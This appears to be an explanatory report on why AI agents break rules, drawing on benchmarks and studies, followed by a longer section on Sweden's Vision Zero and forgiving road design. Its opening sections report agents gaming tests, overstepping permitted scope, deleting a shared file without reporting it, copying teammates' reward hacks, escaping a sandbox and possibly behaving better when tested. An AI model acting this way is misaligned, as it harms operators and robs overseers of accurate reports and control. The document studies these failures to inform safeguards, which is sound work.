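The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents from different developers cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Gray Swan has tested 20 models, scoring each by the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

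| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

The difference between 1% and 60% is certainly meaningful, even with only 25 scenarios, though the difference between 0.8% and 1.1% probably isn't. An operator can greatly reduce violations just by choosing another model. The rates are not forecasts for everyday work, because each scenario presumably offers some opportunity to cheat, and many real tasks don't.

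A low rate can also depend on the test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that in UK AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, one OpenAI model raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out, while an Anthropic model recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. AISI counted any action outside the permitted scope or against an explicit rule. Its automated monitor may miss some cases, so its figures are lower bounds.

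*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about agents. An AI classifier rated 79% of them as causing negligible or minor harm and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people are more likely to post about dramatic failures, so the severe share in ordinary use may be lower. With millions of agents at work, even a very small share of severe failures would do a lot of damage.

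### Pressure to finish

People often break rules because of a deadline, and agents seem to do the same. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models buy office supplies for a simulated company. An environmental regulation required certified suppliers for purchases above $1,000, and these suppliers charged nearly twice as much as the others. When the instructions stated flatly that the law required certified suppliers and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve complied every time.

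The researchers then added pressure. In one condition, the instructions mentioned a small fine that was unlikely to be imposed, and an employee said that the purchase was urgent. Every model's compliance fell to 9% or less. In another version, the instructions also told the agent to follow all applicable laws whatever the user asked. One model complied fully despite the urgency, while the other eleven complied 0% to 45% of the time.

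The urgency result is less damning than it sounds. In that condition, the models were told only that the state had enacted a regulation covering such purchases, which is a softer constraint than an order, though real instructions are often vague too. Most of the models had downloadable weights, and none was among the newest. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, but a drop to below 10% in all twelve models is far too large to be noise.

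Mentioning a penalty could weaken the rule. Given a firm order and no deadline, one Google model complied every time without a penalty, but only 34% of the time when the researchers added the small, unlikely fine. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of day-care centres, in which more parents collected their children late after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price. Five of the twelve models ignored the small fine and kept complying, so an operator can't assume the effect will or won't appear.

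Most of the violations were easy to see, because in 96% of them the agent mentioned the regulation in its stated reasoning before recommending a supplier that broke it. When given a neutral request to double-check, agents that had broken the rule often corrected themselves, while those that had followed it mostly kept their answer. This check takes little effort and no expertise, but someone still has to ask for it, even when the office is busy.

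METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 incidents that combined overreach with deception. None of the agents involved took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase their logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 25 incidents if the organisations had applied it.

### When one agent copies another

Operators increasingly run agents in teams, where agents can copy each other's violations. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty and rejected correct code. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code merely to satisfy the faulty test.

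When working alone, 7% of agents broke this rule. Of the agents that could see the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% broke the rule, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The cheating also carried over to new tasks. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record.

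Vaid added an AI reviewer that rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw these cheats still cheated. The record of rejected work showed later agents how to get past the test. Operators could reduce this cheating by keeping rejected work out of the shared record, though Vaid did not test that. Early warnings from honest agents worked well. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But if the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite a warning.

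The conditions were artificial. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and an honest agent could never pass the faulty test, which gave agents a stronger incentive than usual to copy. Most of the detailed results come from one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so which models cheat more may depend on the setting.

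Operators can lead agents to cheat by what they tell them. Adding one sentence saying that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests raised the number of lone agents that cheated from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68, even though the instructions still prohibited cheating. The agents had two messages about what the organisation wanted, and many followed the one that described how it actually judged their work.

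### How organisations drift

People in organisations learn from accepted violations too. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart after launch in 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber rings had failed to contain hot gas at a joint in one of the booster rockets. The design did not allow for any damage to the rings, but engineers had found some after a flight in 1981 and again on later flights. Each time, they analysed it and judged the risk acceptable, and flights continued. They then treated every safe return as evidence that the damage was tolerable. Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly not broken rules knowingly, but had followed procedure while the group's idea of what was normal changed.

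Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational researcher, described a related process, which he called practical drift, in *Friendly Fire* (2000). The book examines how two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. Snook found that the units involved had gradually adapted the written procedures to suit their own work. For example, helicopters had come to enter the area before the fighters had swept it, although the general order said the fighters went first. Each change made sense for the unit that made it and did no harm for years. The changes became dangerous when the units had to depend on one another, because each assumed the others were still following the original rules.

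Vaughan explains how a group stops noticing its own departures from a standard, and Snook explains why nobody else notices either. Both problems could affect the same operator. If a team skips the check on a sandbox ten times and nothing goes wrong, the eleventh check looks like a waste of time. Meanwhile, the people who switched off the model's other safeguards still assume that someone is checking the sandbox.

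Parts of Anthropic's account resemble Snook's idea. By the spring of 2026, the company was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. These environments are the practice tasks that a model learns from. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed valid warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use. When Anthropic froze changes for about a month and checked, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems. The open internet connection fits Snook's idea better, because two organisations each assumed that the environment was sealed.

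The comparison is imperfect because drift means moving away from a stricter practice, and Anthropic does not say that it ever monitored most evaluations live. If it hadn't, the gap was there from the beginning. Drift is also easy to find after an accident, because investigators look for departures from procedure and most workplaces have plenty of them. The idea is more useful before an accident, when an organisation can compare what people do with what the procedure says and check which other safeguards the difference affects.

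### Training as one layer

If better training made agents reliably well behaved, operators could worry less about safeguards such as sandboxes, which need configuring, and monitors, which sometimes block harmless work. A well-behaved model would also behave well in situations that nobody foresaw. Models are improving. Opus 5.5 resisted every cheat in Vaid's experiments, the best models in Gray Swan's tests rarely cheat, and the rate of harmful actions in Anthropic's replications fell from 80% to 30% with newer models.

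In its September assessment, Anthropic wrote that secure infrastructure would always be only one of several necessary layers and that Claude "should behave appropriately when other layers fail". This is a good reason to train models well, since a better-behaved Mythos 5 would have made the open connection harmless. But the connection should still have been closed. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

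Progress has also been uneven. Mythos 5 was newer than Opus 4.7 but behaved worse in Anthropic's replications. Training, like the other layers, depends on human procedures. When Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments, most of the misbehaviour went well beyond cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly in the same simulations, which the company attributes partly to its efforts to remove such environments. A reviewer who wrongly dismisses a warning about a training task may therefore make the model more likely to misbehave months later.

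Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models do better because of improved training or because they are aware that someone is testing them, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If awareness is the cause, a model could behave well in every test but worse in deployment. Blocking internet access would limit the harm in either case, provided someone has checked that the block works.

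## How does the Safe System approach treat people who break the rules of the road?

Drivers, too, behave better when they think someone is watching, so a road that is safe only for people who obey the rules is dangerous much of the time. The Safe System approach is a road-safety policy that makes designers responsible for keeping foreseeable mistakes and violations from killing or seriously injuring people. It began in Sweden as Vision Zero, which parliament adopted on 9 October 1997. The long-term goal was to eliminate road deaths and serious injuries, though Sweden set no date for this. Crashes that cause only dents or minor injuries are largely outside the policy.

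### A duty that returns to the designer

Claes Tingvall had just become head of traffic safety at the Swedish Road Administration when the infrastructure minister, Ines Uusmann, visited in January 1995. Uusmann asked what Sweden's long-term target for road deaths should be, and Tingvall answered zero. Tingvall recalls in *Vision Zero*, a personal account of the policy's origins, that the room went quiet because the agency was used to weighing safety against mobility and cost. Uusmann, who had a background in workplace safety, wanted to hear more. Tingvall compared the roads to a workplace, where an employer may not trade workers' lives for higher output. That evening, the agency's director general told him that a safety director who talked about zero was unlikely to stay long.

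Less than three years later, the policy passed with a large majority, according to *Origin and Background Vision Zero*, a history by Trafikverket, the Swedish Transport Administration. The biggest change concerned responsibility, which Swedish traffic law had placed almost entirely on road users. Tingvall and Haworth's conference paper *Vision Zero* (1999) set out the new rule in three parts. Designers are always ultimately responsible for the safety of the whole system. Road users must follow the rules that designers set. If users don't follow them through lack of knowledge, acceptance or ability, or if injuries occur, designers must do more to prevent deaths and serious injuries.

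A driver who misses a change in the speed limit lacks knowledge, and one who misjudges a gap in traffic lacks ability. A driver who knows the limit is 50 km/h but thinks it is silly and drives at 65 lacks acceptance. Speeding of this kind is a violation in Reason's sense, so the rule covers deliberate rule-breaking as well as error.

This third step was controversial. Tingvall remembers the sentence being in the draft proposal on some days and gone on others. Belin and Tillgren's *Vision Zero. How a Policy Innovation is Dashed by Interest Conflicts* describes the result as a chain of responsibility that begins and ends with the designers. The government defined designers to include road authorities, carmakers, transport companies, driving schools, health services and almost everyone else except the individual road user.

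The name "Safe System" came from Australia, where Tingvall moved in 1998. The head of Victoria's road agency hated the idea of Vision Zero, so the agency's safety staff gave it a less provocative name. Tingvall treats the two names as synonyms, though each country has its own version.

### From the body to the speed limit

Vision Zero assumes that some crashes will happen and tries to keep their forces within what a human body can survive without lasting harm, whereas traditional road safety tried to prevent crashes. An engineer starts with what the body can tolerate, identifies the kinds of crash possible at a given place, and works out how much of the force a well-designed car and the road can absorb. The speed limit is the highest speed at which the remaining force is tolerable.

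Tingvall and Haworth derived four long-term speed limits in this way. The last column below shows how far something would have to fall to hit the ground at each speed. The Swedish Road Administration also used this comparison in drawings for the public.

| Possible crash | Highest travel speed | Equivalent fall |
|---|---|---|
| Car hits pedestrian | 30 km/h | 3.5 m |
| Car hits the side of another car | 50 km/h | 10 m |
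| Two cars collide head-on | 70 km/h | 19 m |
| Car can hit only the road's own barriers and surroundings | 100 km/h or more | 39 m or more |

The limits are much lower where people are unprotected because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. A 1,500 kg car carries about 52 kilojoules at 30 km/h and about 145 kilojoules at 50 km/h, almost three times as much. Even a modest violation matters, because a car doing 40 km/h in a 30 km/h zone carries 78% more energy than it would at the limit.

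The limits are approximate. The National Academies' *Safe System Design* (2025), an American guide for engineers, puts a pedestrian's average risk of death at 10% when the car hits at 37 km/h, 50% at 68 km/h and 90% at 93 km/h. Other research puts the 10% point at only 30 km/h. The risk rises continuously with speed, and older people are more likely to die at any given speed. The 30 km/h limit is therefore partly a judgment about how much risk to accept. The table gives travel speeds, but the risks depend on the speed at impact, which braking can reduce. A second of hard braking removes about 35 km/h, so a driver who reacts in time will hit the pedestrian much more slowly or not at all.

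This way of setting limits allows higher speeds on roads that are designed to be safer. Where cars can meet head-on, the limit is 70 km/h. If the authority builds a barrier between the two directions, the limit can rise to 100 km/h. If it can't afford the barrier, the limit must stay at 70. Tingvall complains that politicians still set limits partly to save travel time, and remarks that nobody would let parliament decide the maximum load of a bridge.

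Economists objected to putting safety above everything else. Sweden's own transport research institute argued that Vision Zero would use society's resources poorly, and others expected each further life saved to cost more than the last. Tingvall replies that the investment needed to prevent one death a year fell from about 3 billion kronor in 1995 to about 300 million five years later. His figures are a good answer to the prediction of rising costs, but they don't show that spending 300 million kronor on hospitals would save fewer lives.

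### Why a safer junction may have more crashes

Shortly before the minister's visit, Tingvall happened to hear a colleague present a study of roundabouts. The roundabouts greatly reduced deaths among people in cars but made little difference to crashes with minor injuries.

At a junction with traffic lights, a driver who runs a red light can hit the side of another car at full speed. A roundabout has no red light to run, its curve forces drivers to slow down, and cars that do collide usually meet at a shallow angle. A driver who refuses to give way may well cause a crash, but probably a minor one. Road design that keeps the consequences of mistakes and violations mild is called forgiving infrastructure. Tingvall and Haworth accept that a safe junction may have more crashes than a less safe one. An authority that judged its junctions by the number of crashes could therefore replace a safer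 design with a more dangerous one.

But forgiving roads still depend on people obeying some rules. The limits in the table are based on cars of the best current design and seat belts on every occupant. Tingvall and Haworth thought it might be unrealistic to build a road that is safe for people without belts. They wanted cars to ensure the behaviour the road depends on, with interlocks that require a fastened belt or a sober driver, and devices that limit speed. They expected belt interlocks to have little effect in the first five years, because most cars on the road would be older models without them, so other measures would be needed in the meantime.

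Lie and Tingvall (2024), in *Are crash causation studies the best way to understand system failures*, argue that moderate speeding is so common that designers should plan for it, just as they plan for errors. Severe and deliberate violations need special methods, including enforcement and technical barriers. Researchers who classified Swedish road deaths found that severe violations, such as extreme speeding and reckless driving, played a part in 13% of deaths in 1998 and 1999 and 18% from 2016 to 2018. About two-thirds of the deaths involved ordinary people making everyday mistakes, and about a quarter involved people without a seat belt or other protection. Lie and Tingvall think the severe share grew because better cars and roads mainly help people who follow the rules.

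More than 80% of the deaths fell outside the severe category, but people may have broken the law in those crashes too, since going without a belt is usually illegal and moderate speeding did not count as severe. A small team also had to judge what was severe, largely by the energy of the crash. An Australian study with a different definition attributed a much larger share of crashes, though still under half, to extreme behaviour. Even so, the Swedish results suggest that most road deaths could remain if a country stopped every reckless driver.

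### Why warnings come last

The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) has turned this thinking into a ranking that engineers can use to choose among possible improvements. *Safe System Roadway Design Hierarchy* (Hopwood, Little and Gaines, 2024) models the ranking on the hierarchy of controls in workplace safety and divides road measures into four tiers.

The top tier removes severe conflicts, using measures such as a barrier between opposing lanes or a cycle track separated from cars by a kerb. The second tier reduces speeds, for example with narrow lanes or raised crossings, so that a crash involves less energy. The third separates conflicts in time, mostly with signals that let cars and pedestrians use the same space in turn. The bottom tier is meant to make road users more alert, through signs, better lighting or rumble strips, which make a noise when a driver drifts out of lane.

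Warnings come last because they work only if the driver notices them, understands them and chooses to act. A sign does not reduce the energy of a head-on crash if the driver ignores it, while a barrier works equally well for drivers who are asleep, drunk or angry. Of the three causes of failure in the Swedish rule, a sign can address lack of knowledge, and a rumble strip can help with lack of ability by keeping a tired driver in lane. Neither does much about lack of acceptance, since most people who speed have already seen the sign.

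The order is still only a rough guide to how much a measure depends on obedience. Signals rank above warnings, and speed limits belong to the second tier, but drivers can run a red light or ignore a limit. Engineers therefore combine speed limits with self-enforcing roads, whose width and curves make the safe speed feel natural. The National Academies recommend that the speed at which drivers feel comfortable be no higher than the posted limit.

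Hopwood and colleagues advise agencies to consider the top tier first and then add measures from the other tiers, because any single measure may fail. An agency that can't yet afford a barrier might paint a wide buffer between the lanes and build the barrier later.

In practice, the cheapest measures are the most common. FHWA's *The Highway Safety Improvement Program (HSIP) 2023* sorts a year's federally funded safety projects by tier. Half of them, 1,335 projects, were in the bottom tier, compared with 904 in the top one. FHWA assigned each project to the highest tier it fitted, so half the projects did nothing more than raise attention. The average project cost $1.6 million in the top tier and $744,000 in the bottom one, which explains much of the difference, though the top tier received more money in total. Putting up many signs is not necessarily a mistake if the alternative is to do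 nothing at most sites, but measures such as painted buffers are interim only if somebody eventually builds the barrier.

### The dispute over shared responsibility

Governments that adopt the Safe System approach usually describe safety as a responsibility that designers share with road users, who must obey the law. In *The Ultimate Safe System*, Job, Truong and Sakashita (2022) argue that this contradicts the approach's premise that people will make mistakes. A system that needs people to avoid mistakes will sometimes fail, so they consider a system unsafe to exactly the extent that it relies on its users.

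Job and colleagues give the example of a mountain road with a cliff beside it and no barrier. Most countries require drivers to keep their vehicles on the road, so everyone who goes over the edge has broken a rule. The authority can then leave the road as it is, arguing that it is safe for careful drivers. Job and colleagues say some road operators have made this argument. The Vienna Convention of 1968, the basis of traffic rules in many countries, even requires drivers always to be able to stop short of any foreseeable obstruction. Lie and Tingvall consider this rule more or less impossible to follow, so the authorities can blame a driver for almost any crash.

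Job and colleagues therefore propose a stricter definition. In an "Ultimate Safe System", nobody could die or suffer serious injury on the roads, however they or anyone else behaved. Drivers' duties and police enforcement would remain useful only until designers had built such a system. Job and colleagues acknowledge that the system might not protect someone who tampers with a car's speed limiter, at least until designers find a way to prevent tampering.

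However, Lie and Tingvall hold that road users should keep following basic rules, with enforcement and technical support to keep compliance the norm. Existing roads protect people much better if they wear seat belts and stay sober. A driver who speeds past a school also endangers children who have no say in the matter, so it would be odd to hold the road authority wholly responsible for that risk. Some early critics of Vision Zero worried that drivers would stop feeling responsible at all if the policy shifted too much responsibility to designers.

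The philosopher Jessica Nihlén Fahlquist, whose work Belin and Tillgren draw on, resolves part of the dispute by distinguishing two kinds of responsibility. Backward-looking responsibility concerns who deserves blame for what happened, and forward-looking responsibility concerns who should prevent it from happening again. Suppose a driver runs a red light and kills a cyclist. A court may rightly blame the driver. But the driver can't rebuild the junction, and the next person to run that light will probably be someone else. Only the road authority can prevent the next death, and the driver's guilt doesn't reduce its duty to do so. Fahlquist reads Vision Zero as keeping the driver's responsibility and adding a new one for designers.

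The remaining disagreement is about whether blaming drivers distracts people from prevention in practice. Swedish evidence suggests it can. Lie and Tingvall report that police and courts in Sweden still look mainly for a guilty driver. In a study they cite, workplace safety law could have applied to almost 40% of fatal crashes, because someone was driving for work, but police and prosecutors investigated none of them as workplace events.

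Sweden also put little legal force behind the designers' duty. Belin and Tillgren followed the legislation from 1997 to 2009, during which successive official inquiries found that the designers' responsibility was largely unregulated. The outcome was a legal duty for the state road authority on the main European routes, about a fifth of the national network, and safety requirements for the cars that government agencies use. The government had worried about costs and bureaucracy. As a result, a policy designed to work even when drivers disobey the rules came to rely heavily on designers' goodwill. Tingvall, who at first thought ethical guidelines would be enough, now asks whether designers need a legal duty of care.

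Job and colleagues seem right about how to judge whether a road is safe, and their opponents seem right about what to ask of drivers. An authority can require seat belts and fine people who don't wear them, and still work out what will happen to those people in a crash. The mountain road is dangerous because the authority treated the drivers' duty as a reason not to work this out.

### A tolerance limit and a duty to redesign

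Two of these ideas also apply outside traffic. One is to start from a tolerance limit. A road engineer sets a road's speed limit by working back from the impact a body can survive. The designer of another system can ask how large a loss its owner could recover from, then prevent any single action from causing a larger one. For an AI agent, the limit might be the loss of an hour's work on one project, if a backup runs every hour. Better protection would then allow more freedom. A road with a barrier can have a higher speed limit, and an operator with a tested backup could let the agent work with fewer interruptions.

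The comparison is imperfect because researchers can measure how much force a human body can withstand, while an organisation has to decide how much loss it will accept. Some losses are also unacceptable at any level. For example, a backup cannot undo the publication of patients' medical records, so the designer would have to deny the agent any access to them.

The other idea is that a violation creates a duty to redesign. When drivers keep speeding on a road, the Swedish rule requires the road authority to address the problem, whatever a court decides about the drivers. Unlike the habit Reason described of adding another rule after each accident, this requires a change that will work even if people behave as they did before. In the late 1990s, the Swedish Road Administration began studying every fatal crash in depth to learn how it could have prevented the death. The 1997 bill also covers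 injuries that might still happen, so a designer can act before a disaster.

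## Do forgiving roads save people who break the rules?

Eight months after its parliament adopted Vision Zero, Sweden began testing forgiving infrastructure on fast roads. The country had about 3,600 km of 13-metre-wide, two-lane main roads with broad shoulders, where almost 100 people died each year, a quarter of all deaths on national roads. In June 1998, the road administration opened a rebuilt stretch north of Gävle that fitted three lanes into much the same width, a design engineers call a 2+1 road. One lane runs each way, the middle lane changes direction every kilometre or two, and a cable barrier separates the two directions. A driver who falls asleep, drifts over the centre line drunk or overtakes on a blind bend now hits the cable instead of an oncoming car.

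### What happened on the 2+1 roads

In *2+1 Roads with Cable Barriers*, Berdica, Bergh and Carlsson counted the injuries on 25 of these roads up to July 2003, leaving out junctions. They compared the totals with what the road administration's model predicted for ordinary roads of the same class.

| People injured | Predicted without the barrier | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| All injuries | 369 | 346 |
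| Severe injuries and deaths | 110.6 | 54 |
| Deaths | 28.3 | 2 |

About as many people were hurt as before, but half as many were severely injured, and deaths almost disappeared. Two people died, neither of them inside a car. One of the deaths involved a bicycle heading into oncoming traffic in the dark, on a type of road where bicycles are banned, and a barrier between the lanes could not protect against that violation.

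Two deaths are too few to support a precise percentage, and Berdica and colleagues themselves expected a long-term fall of 65–75%. By the middle of 2004, with nearly 1,000 km open, the death rate was about 80% lower than before, and the combined rate of deaths and severe injuries about 55% lower. The final report, Carlsson's *Evaluation of 2+1-roads with cable barriers* (2009), followed the programme until 2007, and its results were close to the interim ones. Vadeby, in *Results*, gives the final fall in deaths as 77%. The combined fall in deaths and serious injuries varied with the type of road, according to a table from Carlsson's report reprinted in iRAP's *The Swedish 2+1 with wire rope median*.

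| Type of 2+1 road | Speed limit | Fall in deaths and serious injuries, including junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Expressway with barrier | 110 km/h | 57% |
| Expressway with barrier | 90 km/h | 62% |
| Ordinary road with barrier | 110 km/h | 39% |
| Ordinary road with barrier | 90 km/h | 63% |
| Painted lines, no barrier | 90 km/h | 31% |

The last row is the most useful for judging how much a design depends on drivers obeying the rules. Painted 2+1 roads have a similar lane layout, but a driver can cross the line at any time. At the same speed limit, roads with a barrier had about twice the reduction of painted roads. The roads may have differed in other ways, so the barrier may not account for the whole gap. Slides from Trafikverket give a fall of 70–75% in deaths and severe injuries, but Carlsson's table has figures that high only for 90 km/h stretches between junctions.

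Crashes as a whole became more common. On nine roads with complete records, the accident rate was about 45% higher than on ordinary roads of the same kind, mostly because cars hit the cable. Drivers on the Gävle road hit it 300 times in about five years. The police had reports on about 30% of these strikes. Most of those began with a skid, a flat tyre or a loss of control, and Berdica and colleagues attributed the rest to poor concentration. Before the rebuilding, a driver could drift over the line and come back in time without leaving a record, but the same lapse now damages the car and the barrier.

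Crews mend the cable from the overtaking lane while traffic passes them, and one car crashed at high speed into the equipment closing the lane. The barrier therefore moves a little of the risk from drivers to road workers, which an evaluation that counts only road users' injuries could miss.

### How much of the fall could be luck?

The first barrier went up on a stretch that had had many fatal accidents, according to Trafikverket's *Median Barriers*, so some of any later fall in deaths could be regression to the mean. Suppose ten similar roads each average two deaths a year. In a given year, one of them could easily have five by chance. If the authority puts a barrier on that road, deaths will probably fall back towards two the next year even if the barrier does nothing. If they fell to two, a simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute a 60% fall to the barrier.

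Berdica and colleagues largely avoided this problem because they compared the new roads with a prediction for ordinary roads, not with the same roads' worst years. But their prediction assumed roadsides with no safety improvements, and the real roadsides were, on average, somewhat better than that before the rebuilding. Correcting for this lowers the estimated reduction in severe injuries and deaths from 51% to 46%. The builders also cleared trees and rocks, and resurfaced many of the roads, so the 46% includes the effects of those changes as well as the barrier.

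Later studies corrected for regression to the mean directly, using the empirical Bayes method, which replaces a road's earlier count with a weighted average of that count and the number expected on similar roads. With equal weights, the unlucky road above would start from 3.5 deaths instead of five. If deaths then fell to one, the estimated reduction would be 71% rather than 80%.

Vadeby (2016), in *Traffic safety effects of narrow 2+1 roads with median barrier in Sweden*, used a control group and a limited version of this correction to study roads only about 9 metres wide. Deaths and serious injuries fell by 50%, and the correction made very little difference to that figure. The study covered only a short period after rebuilding, but the result is more impressive because the authorities also raised the speed limit on almost all of these roads from 90 to 100 km/h.

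Evidence from elsewhere is similar. *An Empirical Bayes before-after evaluation of road safety effects* (2017) examined a Norwegian two-lane road that became a divided four-lane motorway. After correction, the number of people killed or seriously injured fell by 75%, but the number of injury accidents hardly changed. *Development of Crash Modification Factors for Installation of High-Tension Cable Median Barriers* also found fewer fatal and severe crashes but substantially more minor ones. Regression to the mean probably explains only a small part of the Swedish fall.

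Centre-line rumble strips, a cheaper treatment for the same kind of crash, reduced deaths and serious injuries on Swedish two-lane roads by about 15% after the same correction. A rumble strip can wake a drowsy driver, but it won't stop one who has decided to overtake. This probably explains part of why barriers achieve a larger reduction, of about 50%, and it fits the American ranking that puts warnings last.

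### How many of the dead had broken a rule?

The evaluations of 2+1 roads counted casualties without separating drivers who obeyed the law from those who didn't. Two studies of fatal crashes, one in South Australia and one in New Zealand, help fill this gap.

*System Failures and Extreme Behaviour in Fatal and Injury Crashes* (Wundersitz and Raftery, 2025) classed 70% of 157 fatal crashes and 93% of 235 injury crashes in South Australia as system failures. The rest involved extreme behaviour. *Contributing Factors to Fatal Crashes* (Wrightson, Mackie and colleagues, 2026) found reckless or extreme behaviour in 52% of 200 fatal crashes in New Zealand.

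The South Australian label "system failure" can mislead, because it may cover crashes involving an illegal act that falls short of extreme behaviour. Wrightson and colleagues report that 22% of the fatal crashes were of this kind, which allows a closer comparison.

| Fatal crashes | South Australia, 2014–15 | New Zealand, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless or extreme behaviour | 30% | 52% |
| Other illegal behaviour | 22% | 16% |
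| Neither | 48% | 32% |

Much of the remaining difference may come from definitions. In the New Zealand study, driving 20 km/h over the limit counted as reckless, while the South Australian threshold was 50% over. A driver doing 125 km/h in a 100 km/h zone would be reckless in the New Zealand study but not in the South Australian one. The New Zealand study also counted medicines that affect driving, which the South Australian study left out. Drugs alone put a crash in the middle category, but drugs combined with something like speeding made it reckless. A positive test shows only that a drug was present, perhaps from a day or two earlier, so some of these drivers may not have been impaired.

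The samples also differed. The South Australian researchers had coroners' files, while the New Zealand researchers relied mainly on police reports completed at or soon after the crash. The New Zealand crashes were also about ten years more recent. In South Australia, the share of fatal crashes attributed to extreme behaviour had been falling. *The relative contribution of system failures and extreme behaviour* (Wundersitz, Baldock and Raftery, 2014) had classed only 54% of earlier fatal crashes as system failures, and a decline in drink-driving may explain part of the change. In New Zealand, once the researchers left drugs out, the reckless share of crashes involving only cars and other light vehicles was about the same as in 2015–16.

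The severity of the crash matters at least as much as the definition. In 72% of the South Australian injury crashes, everyone involved had obeyed the law, compared with almost half of the fatal ones. Extreme speed or an unworn seat belt can turn an injury into a death, so reckless people are overrepresented in fatal crashes. A government that studied only deaths would overestimate how much road harm comes from recklessness.

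Together with the Swedish results, these figures make it unlikely that barriers save only people who obey the law. If about half of the fatal crashes on the Swedish roads involved an illegal act, as in South Australia, a barrier that worked only in the other half could have reduced deaths by at most about 50%, but deaths fell by 77%. This calculation is rough because the South Australian figures come from a different country and cover every kind of road. It would fail only if rule-breaking were much rarer in fatal crashes on the Swedish roads than in South Australia.

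### Why a reckless crash is usually a road failure as well

Wrightson and colleagues describe a drunk driver who lost control of a pickup truck on a winding road in the evening. The driver had also taken illicit drugs and was not wearing a seat belt. The speed limit was 100 km/h, though traffic there typically travelled at 62 km/h. The road had no barrier at the edge, and the truck was 20 years old, with a two-star safety rating and no front airbags. A lower limit, a roadside barrier or a safer vehicle might each have changed the outcome, even though the driver was reckless.

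The researchers looked for failures under four headings: the road, the speed environment, the vehicle and the road user. They found failures under at least two headings in 99% of crashes, and most reckless crashes had several. This is to be expected, because a fatal crash usually requires both a dangerous act and surroundings that don't protect against it. Many people drive drunk without dying, and those who leave the road where a barrier stops them mostly don't appear in a study of deaths.

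But the 99% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The road user heading applied in every crash, so a failure under any other heading was enough to bring the count to two. Each of the other three headings applied in more than 70% of crashes. If they were independent and each applied in 70%, at least one would apply in 97% of crashes by chance. The vehicle heading also covered the absence of fairly new features such as lane-keeping assistance, which many old cars lack whether or not they crash. Wrightson and colleagues acknowledge that a failure may be present without contributing much to the death.

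The evidence is more convincing for the 49 crashes, mostly head-on, in which light vehicles collided with other vehicles. Reckless or other illegal behaviour played a part in 74% of these, and in 67% a vehicle had left its lane on a fast rural road that lacked a relevant barrier. Both must have been true in at least 41% of the crashes. Swedish cable barriers have been shown to prevent such collisions. When they prevent a head-on crash, they also protect the people in the other car, who may have done nothing wrong.

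This protection is more limited for people who don't wear seat belts. About 98% of people on New Zealand's roads wear one, but the victim was unbelted in 34% of the country's light-vehicle crashes. Of all the crashes with an unworn belt, 76% involved drugs or alcohol over the limit. Forgiving roads and cars are designed for people wearing belts, so they will probably do more for someone who breaks one rule than for someone who breaks several at once.

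### Do people drive worse when they feel safer?

Critics of forgiving design argue that it partly defeats itself. According to the theory of risk compensation, people who feel safer take more risks, which offsets some or all of the added protection.

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case for this in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). In the 1960s, the United States began to require protective equipment in new cars, including seat belts and padded dashboards. Engineering studies implied that deaths would be 20% higher without it. Peltzman used data from 1947 to 1965 to estimate how the death rate varied with factors such as income, drinking, speed and the share of young drivers, then projected the rate forward. Actual deaths after regulation were about as high as the projection, so he concluded that riskier driving had cancelled nearly all of the benefit. His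 national figures also suggested that fewer people died inside cars and more pedestrians died, as one would expect if protected drivers took more risks.

This method is weak because its result depends entirely on the projection. *Evaluating the Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (Graham and Garber, 1984) found that Peltzman's result was sensitive to how the model was built, and that reasonable alternatives implied the rules had saved lives. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) used a better test, which was possible because American states adopted belt laws at different times. If belts made drivers reckless, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died as belt use rose. The paper found no significant evidence of this, and total deaths fell, though by less than the government's road-safety agency had estimated.

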